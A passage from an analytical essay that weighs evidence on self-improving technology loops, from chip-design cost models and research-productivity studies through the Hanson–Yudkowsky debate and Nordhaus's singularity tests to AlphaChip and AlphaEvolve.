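| 1990 | starting point | | 4,000 |
| 1993 | in-house placement and routing | 1.39× | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "tall-thin engineer", who follows a design through many stages | 1.64× | 9,090 |
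| 1997 | reuse of small blocks | 4.4× | 40,000 |
| 1999 | reuse of large blocks | 1.39× | 56,000 |
| 2001 | integrated tools from RTL to layout | 1.64× | 91,000 |

Salary and overheads per engineer start at $181,568 in 1990 and rise by 5% a year, while tools start at $99,301 per engineer and rise by 3.9% a year. By 2001, a designer with tools therefore costs about $462,000 a year. Designing three million gates takes 33 designer-years, or $15.2 million, at 91,000 gates per designer per year, compared with 750 designer-years, or $346 million, at 4,000 gates. Both results are within about 1% of the published ones.

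The counterfactual is what the design would have cost if productivity had stayed at its 1990 level. It is 22.7 times the actual cost because productivity rose by that factor, from 4,000 to 91,000, so the dollar figures are not independent evidence that the tools worked. The higher figure still assumes the design software engineers had in 1990, which included SPICE, automatic layout and logic synthesis.

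Most of the 22.7-fold gain did not come from programs either. The two kinds of reuse account for a factor of 6.1 and the tall-thin engineer for 1.6. Placement and routing and the integrated tools together account for 2.3, or about 8% a year. Removing only these two advances would raise the estimated cost to $34 million, a tenth of the published counterfactual. These figures somewhat understate software's contribution, because engineers need programs to fit reused blocks together and check the result.

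The gains look like judgements rather than measurements. In-house placement and large-block reuse have the same gain, 38.9%, and the tall-thin engineer and the integrated tools both have 63.6%. The level of productivity is uncertain too. A Japanese working group put it at 6 to 12 times Dataquest's figure for 1999. The chapter's own requirements table gives 1.2 million transistors (300,000 gates) per designer-year for 2001, more than three times the figure in the cost model.

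The model also implies that productivity grew by 32.8% a year, but the productivity gap cited in the same chapter is based on 21%. At 21%, the estimated cost without the advances falls from $342 million to about $123 million.

Later editions of the model estimated even larger savings. They put the design cost of a portable consumer device in 2011 at $25.7 million, against $7.7 billion without the advances made between 1993 and 2009. Kahng reports these figures in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, an insider's account of the roadmap's design group. He lists the cost model among the group's examples of "advocacy and messaging", intended to show the value of a field whose research funding had stagnated. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported industry complaints that the cost chart used data from a single company and a single design.

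Companies would not have spent $7.7 billion designing such a chip. They would have built a simpler one, used more memory or done without. According to the ITRS chapter, companies without new design technology would have to settle for chips with less valuable content. The loss from having no new tools is therefore the value of the better chip minus the value of the simpler one. That loss could be far smaller than the difference between the two design costs. The model is reasonable evidence that designers became several times as productive between 1990 and 2001, but weak evidence of how much of that gain came from software.

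### Eighteen times the researchers

The roadmap's authors asked how much harder design would have been without progress in the tools. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much effort the industry's progress took with all of its tools in use. They define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

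For Moore's law, the economists used the growth rate of the number of transistors on a processor. Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, which makes each year's number 41% higher than the last. The economists calculated the effective number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so higher pay alone does not count as more research.

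They found that this number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, the division gives:

$$\frac{0.35}{1} = 0.35 \;\text{ in 1971}, \qquad \frac{0.35}{18} \approx 0.019 \;\text{ in 2014}$$

Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, the larger workforce would have made growth 18 times as fast.

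Bloom and colleagues assume that the numerator, the growth rate of transistor counts, is constant because the counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The fall in research productivity therefore mirrors the rise in research effort. The fall is large in every version, but its size depends on which spending is counted. It is 8-fold when counting only the share of each firm's research attributed to semiconductors based on its patents, and 26-fold on a broader measure. For Intel and AMD alone it is 352-fold, but mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

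The sample seems to leave out independent EDA companies, but including them would hardly change the result. The whole EDA industry had fewer than 6,000 research and development engineers in the early 2000s, according to Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*.

### Two readings of a steady curve

Growth stayed steady through four decades of better tools, which might mean that the loop was too weak to matter. Synthesis, automatic layout and reuse arrived one after another, but none visibly changed the growth rate. How many transistors fit on a chip depends largely on how finely a factory can print, and a faster layout program does little to improve lenses or etching. The loop was also slow. Kahng estimated in 2001 that a new method took as long as five to seven years to get from publication into everyday design work, by which time the problem had changed. The industry also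 needed 18 times as many researchers, which would be odd if the tools had greatly multiplied the work each one could do.

The same facts also fit a strong loop offset by rising difficulty. Tools that made each engineer far more productive would not bend the curve if each generation of chips was harder to design by the same factor, which is roughly what Seitz described. The economists' measure can't reveal such a loop. The economists point out that useful ideas from other fields would show up as higher research productivity. Better tools and cheaper computing would too, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity already includes any help they gave.

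To see how much a steady curve can hide, suppose that tools multiplied the output of each researcher by some factor between 1971 and 2014. The underlying difficulty must then have risen by 18 times that factor:

| Assumed gain from tools | Implied rise in difficulty | Growth in 2014 with 1971 tools, at the same density and effort |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18× | 35% |
| 5× | 90× | 7% |
| 22.7× | 409× | 1.5% |

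The last row uses the cost model's figure only as an illustration, because that figure covers designers over 11 years, not all chip research. All three rows produce the same 35% growth and the same 18-fold rise in effort, so those two series alone are not enough to determine which row is right.

The industry's planning habits would have made a strong feedback loop even harder to detect. Chip makers often treated the next doubling as a target and planned their research to meet it, as Bloom and colleagues note. A company that is on schedule can respond to a better tool by hiring fewer people than it otherwise would, instead of finishing early, and nobody records the hiring it avoided.

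The table's rows differ on when, if ever, the loop began to raise the rate of progress. If the first row is right, it never did, but if the last row is right, it had been doing so for decades, and Moore's law would have ended long ago without it.

Neither reading allows for self-sustaining acceleration. Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Even with help from tools, maintaining the same percentage growth took about 14% more effort with each doubling, which is why Jones reports a small positive exponent for chips. His equation implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014.

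### Data that could separate the two readings

The most direct test would be to time comparable teams working from the same specification, some with the tools of 1990 and others with those of 2010. If the loop were strong, the second group would finish many times sooner. The industry's records can't replace this test because the reference designs kept changing. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes how the roadmap went from one system-on-chip model in 2001 to several in later editions, with more and more graphics cores and radio circuits.

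Calendar time for new chips is easier to find but much less informative. The roadmap put the design cycle of a new system-on-chip at 12 months in 2001. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) credits design software with making it possible to design chips with more than a billion transistors in under a year. Design time therefore hardly changed while chips became far larger, but this would show a large gain in productivity only if teams had stayed the same size and designed most of those transistors from scratch.

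Staff-years per design would answer part of that question, provided the records separate new logic from memory and reused blocks. Transistor counts can't replace them, because Numetrics, a company that measures design productivity for chip makers, found little correlation between the number of transistors on a chip and the effort of designing it. Numetrics proposed a unit of output that accounts for difficulty. Such a unit could show whether designers became better at equally hard work, but if analysts define difficulty by the effort a chip takes with current tools, the measure will miss the gain from better tools.

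It would also help to know whether design or manufacturing held up each generation of chips. A single chip usually took months or years to design and only weeks to manufacture. But if the whole industry was waiting for finer printing, faster design could not have brought the next doubling forward. Evidence that factories could print more transistors than designers could use would instead suggest that design tools limited progress.

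After 2007, each new generation of chip printing still offered twice the density, but density in actual products rose only 1.6-fold per generation, according to Kahng, in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*. After three generations at that rate, products would have about half the density that printing allowed. Kahng calls this shortfall a "design capability gap" and argues that weak design methods and tools may have contributed more to it than the restrictions of modern printing. Reliability margins and variation between transistors also contributed, so design software doesn't account for the whole shortfall.

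Kahng's figures favour the second reading, at least for those years. If tools had been offsetting rising difficulty, progress should have slowed when the tools stopped keeping up, and density did grow more slowly. If printing density doubles every two years, a 1.6-fold gain in product density per generation is a continuous growth rate of about 23% a year instead of 35%. If the same slowdown applied to the growth measured by Bloom and colleagues, research productivity would have fallen about 27-fold by 2014 rather than 18-fold. For the decades before 2007, when density in products kept pace with printing, the figures do not show whether better design software would have made any difference to density growth.

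## The 2008 debate and the search for acceleration in long records

The steady improvement in chips is consistent with either a weak self-improvement loop or a strong one offset by rising difficulty. In late 2008 two bloggers argued over what records like this imply for AI. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected AI to spread through the economy much as earlier tools had. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

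### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools often help improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

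The closest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people solve complex problems. His proposal, which Nielsen (2015) quotes in a set of slides, described a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks". The team planned to "bootstrap" by building tools for its own use, then using them to build better ones. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson judged that its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

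Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software. Gains also spread because competitors copy ideas that leak out, and shared standards make copying easier. When firms need inputs from one another, a gain for one also benefits its suppliers.

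Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead, and explained why with made-up numbers. Suppose an inventor expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their work is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%, because the software doesn't help writers think of better sentences. And if a company creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%.

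Hanson doubted that computers had done so little for office workers. Yudkowsky answered that most of the workers' gains were irrelevant, because only improvements that help make better tools can contribute to a feedback loop. Both men could explain Engelbart's failure, so it is weak evidence about which of them was right about AI.

### Brains that stayed the same

They disagreed mainly about what would happen once the tool did the thinking. Yudkowsky argued that every earlier feedback loop had depended on human brains, which stayed roughly the same. Farming fed more inventors and science gave them better methods, but nobody could use the results to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms, he thought, would be improving the system that produces the improvements.

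Yudkowsky did not think that a system would take off just because it could improve itself. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It won a championship in a space-war game, but its self-improvements soon stopped leading to new ones, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall like this or to take off, because anything in between would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

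The research equation supports him only if outside inputs are fixed. If staff and computing power are growing, many intermediate outcomes are possible, because even a loop at half the critical strength can lift growth to a higher, steady rate. Hanson similarly argued that a loop of factors that each encourage the next need not produce accelerating growth. He also asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes in the design of a mind, when many earlier innovations had widened the range of things people could improve.

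### Intel's engineers

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test whether chip making was already a strong feedback loop. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to about 19 in the first case and 17 in the second.

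At one doubling every 18 months, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. If a 100-fold change in the engineers' computers alters the pace of progress by only 6%, as the guess implies, then 1% faster computers raise that pace by about 0.012%, an elasticity of 0.012. Jones's exponent for chips gives a direct elasticity of 0.8. If computer speed rises in step with chip density, the two elasticities add up to 0.81, well below the threshold of one for self-sustaining acceleration.

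Yudkowsky had no data from Intel and invited correction. His figure for the older computers looks far too small. A layout program that ran for ten hours in 2008 would have needed about six weeks on a machine a hundredth as fast, if the design fitted into its memory at all. Yudkowsky himself remarked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that engineers by then needed computer assistance to design the largest processors, which had over two billion transistors. His guess for the faster computers is easier to defend. Losing a tool can halt work even where a better version would save little time. The answers for older and faster computers may therefore be very different, and an onset of acceleration depends on what better tools add.

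Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed. If each doubling takes them 18 months of their own time, the first takes 18 months of calendar time, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. He called this scenario unrealistic, and physical limits would end it early. He used it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. Chips from six doublings ahead would change little for Intel's human engineers, but the simulated engineers would work 64 times as fast.

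Rising difficulty would not necessarily prevent such a speed-up. With the notation of the research equation, and with research effort growing in step with chip technology $A$, today's 35% growth rate gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.35\,A^{2-\beta}$$

where $A$ starts at 1. For any $\beta$ below one, $A$ becomes infinite after $1/(0.35(1-\beta))$ years. That is 2.9 years if progress gets no harder and 3.6 years with Jones's estimate of 0.2 for chips. With a value of 3, his estimate for the American economy, growth would fade instead.

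Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2013, arguing that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips grew 18-fold, and growing effort can produce exponential progress even when $\beta$ is well above one. His conclusion holds for chips only because progress was much faster than the growth in effort.

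### Which curves to trust

Hanson distrusted theories built on quantities that nobody had measured, such as the difficulty of making better minds, and preferred to extend patterns that had worked in familiar cases. Yudkowsky objected that a pattern may depend on conditions that AI would change. He recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the pace should depend on who the engineers are, and should increase if they worked faster.

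His example of the danger in extending curves was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite with a neutron-absorbing rod in it. Each time the team pulled the rod out a little, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Anyone relying on the earlier readings alone would have expected another plateau, but Fermi had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce.

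Nobody had a comparable calculation for AI research. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own model supported only vague predictions. Hanson's approach has a different weakness, because people choose different patterns to extend. Kurzweil extended Moore's law, while Hanson extended a series of jumps in economic growth, including those that came with farming and industry, and their forecasts had little in common.

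### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looks for signs of acceleration in American economic statistics. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow ever faster, and dates it to when growth passes 20% a year.

Whether cheaper computing makes growth speed up depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs, especially labour, with "information capital" such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their money on it. The economy then depends more and more on its fastest-improving input, and growth speeds up. If it is below one, the share spent on computing shrinks and the slowly improving inputs limit growth. The same is true of consumers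 choosing between cheap digital goods and everything else.

In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. He derived seven signs that should appear along the way and checked each of them:

| Expected sign | What the American data show | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with fast-falling prices | A slight tendency the other way, which lowers consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | No |
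| Productivity growth rises | An average of 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, and slightly less after 1990 | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Up by about 0.2 points a year since 1990, or nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Yes |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | No |
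| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, but 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Even the two positive results do not suggest that a singularity is close. Nordhaus extended both trends and found that growth would take roughly a century or more to reach 20% a year. The evidence on information capital is also mixed, because the share of computers and related equipment fell after 1990.

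The tests are less informative about self-improvement loops. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus was testing whether computing could take over the economy, which it might do without computers helping to design better computers. Chip design could also speed up for years with little visible effect on national productivity.

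A small sector has little influence on the total at first. In another of Nordhaus's examples, computers make up 2% of consumer spending and their relative prices fall by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6% after a decade, and growth in total consumption rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a change that small. So although the 2015 data were good evidence against an imminent explosion in economic growth, they were weak evidence against a feedback loop that had recently begun in one industry.

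### Returns to software research

Records of software itself provide more direct evidence. An early collection was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logic solvers, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps. Her collection did not include the research effort behind these gains, so it could not show whether software was getting harder to improve.

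Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out ways to do so. They start from Jones's equation and estimate the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

which they call the returns to research effort. When both inputs and efficiency grow at constant rates, $r$ is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and programs become 15% more efficient each year, $r$ is 1.5.

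This simple division gives only a rough answer. A better method needs at least four measurements of efficiency, and the research effort between them, because the equation has three unknowns. Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ by statistical fitting if the records are long, but for short records Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it according to how well each value fits the data. Their models also allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in the chess program Stockfish in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

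For computer chess they estimated an $r$ of about 0.83. Their ranges for four other fields, each with a 90% probability of containing the true value, were very wide:

| Field | Range for $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical conditions (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

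The range is wide partly because nobody knows which researchers to count. For chess, the right input might be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A new field's core group often grows much faster than the wider community. If efficiency grows by 40% a year, the core group by 50% and the community by 10%, $r$ is 0.8 when measured against the core group and 4 when measured against the community.

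Efficiency is also hard to measure. A new algorithm may save little computing on small problems and a great deal on large ones, so no single figure describes the gain. If effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, many combinations of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ fit the data about equally well. Erdil and colleagues report that they often cannot even rule out $\lambda = 0$, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress.

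These estimates matter because of what would happen if AI systems did all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used them in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to ask whether software progress could then speed up without more hardware. If the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to software efficiency $A$, then effort is proportional to $A$ and the growth rate becomes

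$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning $r$ is above one. Eth and Davidson considered the evidence strong enough to treat such an explosion as a real possibility. Of the four ranges in the table, only the one for logic solvers lies entirely above one, and the estimate for chess is below one.

$r$ can be above one without a loop having started. Chips had an $r$ of about 5 for four decades, with no acceleration, because people did most of the research and their numbers did not rise in step with chip density. $r$ measures how much progress more effort would bring, not how much the tools add to effort. Past estimates of $r$ may also be too high for Eth and Davidson's purpose. Erdil and colleagues warn that growing computing power for experiments may have produced some of the progress that their calculation attributes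 to researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, that contribution would stop growing.

### How long a record must be

Both sides of the debate cared about the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year. In a hyperbola the percentage itself rises, reaching infinity at a definite date. If growth starts at $g_0$ and that date is $T$ years away, the growth rate after $t$ years is

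$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1-t/T}$$

Suppose a technology starts with growth of 10% a year and follows a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 50 years. Its growth rate will be 12.5% after ten years and 16.7% after twenty. Yet over the first ten years, the best-fitting exponential stays within about 2% of the hyperbola, and few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect a gap that small.

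The bend takes longer to detect in noisier data. If each yearly measurement has an independent random error of about 10%, a standard test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm needs a little over 20 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By then, growth has reached 17% a year.

Acceleration is harder to detect when random shocks carry over from year to year than when errors affect only one measurement. Real breakthroughs do carry over, as when neural networks made every later version of Stockfish stronger too. If the shocks are the same size as the errors but last in this way, the analyst needs about 33 of the 50 years, and growth by then is 29%. More frequent measurements would help with the one-off errors but not much with lasting shocks, because splitting a year into months does not create more breakthroughs to average over.

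Even a clear bend can have causes other than hyperbolic growth. Growth can speed up at the start of a boom that later levels off, or while a fast-growing part of an industry overtakes a slower one. Fitting a hyperbola to such data will still produce a date at which the curve reaches infinity.

### Dating a change and explaining it

Instead of fitting a single curve, analysts can ask whether the trend changed at a particular time. The simplest structural-break test fits two straight lines that meet at a date $T$:

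$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-T) + \text{error}$$

Here $y_t$ is usually the logarithm of the technology's level, $b$ is the old growth rate and $c$ is the change after $T$. If the data would be very unlikely with $c = 0$, the analyst concludes that the trend has changed. When the date isn't known in advance, a computer can try every possible date and keep the one that fits best. The evidence then has to meet a stricter standard, because when many dates are tried, some will look like turning points by chance.

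Nordhaus's figures for capital's share of income show that a statistically convincing break in a trend can leave both the forecast and the cause uncertain. He fitted one break at 1990 and another at 2000, and both easily passed the usual tests. Capital's share of the whole economy would reach around 2100 the 80% level at which growth takes off in his simulation if the steeper trend since 2000 continued, but would take more than two centuries to get there on the trend since 1990. Nordhaus also did not know why the share had risen. Some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors, which have nothing to do with better computers.

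In the equation, $c$ includes the effects of everything that changed at about the same time. A new research method, a doubling of staff and a better design tool can each produce the same bend. The cause of Stockfish's jump is known only because its developers recorded what they had changed.

Break tests also work best on sudden changes, so an analyst would easily find a one-time jump from a new tool but would probably miss a feedback loop that starts slowly.

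## AI that designs chips and speeds up its own training, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 Google has used AI to lay out parts of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs its AI models. In 2025 it reported that another of its AI systems had sped up the training of the models that system runs on. These feedback loops are more direct than those in the long records of chips and software, because AI is improving the chips and training that AI itself depends on. Observers can trace a gain from one step of the loop to the next instead of looking for a change in a long-term trend.

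### How AlphaChip places blocks

One section of a chip can contain millions of small logic gates and a few hundred large ready-made blocks called macros, most of which are memories. Engineers usually place the macros first and fit the gates around them. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a program to do this job using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They described the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and in the journal *Nature* in 2021. Google later named it AlphaChip.

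The program divides the empty layout into a grid and puts down one macro at a time. A neural network chooses each position from the list of connections and the macros already in place. When all the macros are down, a simpler method arranges clusters of gates around them. The program then scores the layout:

$$\text{cost} = \text{wire length} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

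Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. On Ariane, a public processor design, one of Google's own runs scored 0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868, or 0.79. The reward is the negative of this score, and over many attempts the network learns to choose moves that lead to layouts with low scores. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip first trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, which makes it better and faster on new ones.

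The *Nature* paper claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power consumption, performance and area. Google DeepMind says the same work takes people weeks or months. Google used ten AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which taped out (went to the factory as a finished design) in August 2020. It used 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in the next TPU, Trillium, in October 2022. Google also used seven in a general-purpose processor, and the chip company MediaTek adapted the method for its own products.

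### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics objected that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives and had not released enough code and data for others to check the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts and ran the method on public designs. Human experts and simulated annealing (the swapping method from 1983) did better in most cases.

The 2023 tests also covered a step that critics said the *Nature* paper had not disclosed. Before AlphaChip started, a commercial design tool had given every component a rough position, and Google's program used these positions when it grouped gates into clusters. The wires were up to 10% shorter with the starting positions than without them, so the commercial tool might have deserved some of the credit.

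Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, compared running times using data from Kahng's group. Google's program took 32 hours, annealing took 12.5 hours, and a commercial placement program from Cadence took three minutes. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University calculated that Google's method needed an average of 35% more wire than the best academic program across 18 chips. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports both comparisons. Both rely on results from Kahng's group, so neither is independent confirmation.

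Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 test had left out pre-training, the method's main advantage. They said that on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six. They also objected that the test ended training too early, relied on older chip technology and used 26 programs to gather experience, compared with Google's 512. When they reran one TPU block without the starting positions, its wires were about 1% shorter. By then, *Nature* had reviewed the original paper a second time and upheld it.

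Both sides have commercial ties. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run their own chip design company, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

Kahng's group then redid its experiments to address the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* passed peer review in December 2025. The new experiments used a pre-trained network that Google had released, ten times as many programs to gather experience, twice the recommended training and some designs in 7-nanometre technology. Annealing still produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on timing in most of them. Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On one four-core processor, AlphaChip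 used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics chip as ten processors, while annealing used about 900. Cadence's program used fewer than three processor-hours and needed 30% less wire than AlphaChip.

Some of the new results favoured Google. The starting positions no longer made much difference, and pre-training let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros that an untrained network failed on.

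AlphaChip's reward may be part of the problem. Across 30 good layouts, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between the cost that AlphaChip is rewarded for lowering and the final wire length, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation with the worst timing error was only 0.05. A layout can therefore earn a high reward without making a fast chip. Goldie and colleagues consider such weak correlations normal in machine learning.

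On public designs, the evidence now favours the older tools over AlphaChip. In late 2025, Cheng and colleagues still knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by outsiders. Researchers continue to build on the idea of using reinforcement learning for placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with introducing the idea but criticises how many attempts the method needs to learn.

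The public tests can't show how well AlphaChip works on TPUs, because Google has not released those designs. The best evidence in its favour is a blind comparison its inventors ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts, and AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied.

AlphaChip's contribution to a self-improvement loop depends on how its layouts compare with those Google would otherwise have used. If a commercial program could have done as well in minutes, AlphaChip added almost nothing to the TPUs that contain its layouts. It is also doubtful that the TPUs helped improve AlphaChip, since it trained on graphics chips rather than TPUs in the published experiments. The tape-outs did not come any faster either, with 13 months between them both times, although the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. Two intervals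 are weak evidence, especially if Google simply planned a new TPU each year.

### From a 23% gain to a 1% gain

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs by keeping a population of them, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best go into the next round. Kernels suit this method because a computer can quickly check whether a new version gives the right answer and how long it takes.

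Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, reported in 2025 that it had achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in this case the tool helped speed up the training of the models it depends on.

The difference between the two percentages comes from the kernel's small share of the work. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. If $s$ is the kernel's share of training time, then

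$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 5.3\%$$

Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale but adds little to the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training triples every year. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 110 separate 1% gains a year to match that rate.

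The engineering time saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues said AlphaEvolve had shortened the tuning of kernels from months of engineering work to days of automated search. They also said it had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The chip would have had this simplification without AlphaEvolve, because ordinary synthesis software also found it later in the design process.

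Meta published similar figures in *KernelEvolve* (2025). Its agents cut the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours, and their kernels ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. *KernelEvolve* claims only that these kernels were competitive with ones experts wrote by hand. Many of Meta's kernels run models that choose advertisements. Those models don't write kernels, so speeding them up saves money but doesn't help Meta develop better kernels.

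People still do much of the work around such searches. In a kernel-writing contest described in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people set the goal, built the tests, gathered reference code and decided which results to accept. The agents searched for faster code within those limits. When progress stalled, people switched between GPT and Claude models.

### Staff time and agents that design whole chips

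Chip makers have published few figures on staff time, and those are their own estimates. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave one of the more specific ones in 2022. He said that each time Nvidia moved to a new manufacturing technology, about ten people had spent most of a year redrawing its library of standard cells, the ready-made gates from which engineers assemble a chip. By then, he said, an AI program could do 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of graphics chips, leaving people to finish the rest.

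How much human work this saves depends on how hard the remaining 8% of cells are. If they are no harder than the others, the work falls by a factor of 12.5. If they used to take 30% of the effort, it falls by a factor of 3.3. Dally's figures cover only one task, so they don't show how much sooner Nvidia finished a chip.

By 2026 companies were selling agents for larger parts of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists agents for chip design and verification launched by Cadence and Siemens. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent that went further, turning a 219-word specification into the full layout of a small processor in 12 hours without human help. They put the processor's performance about level with a 2011 Intel Celeron.

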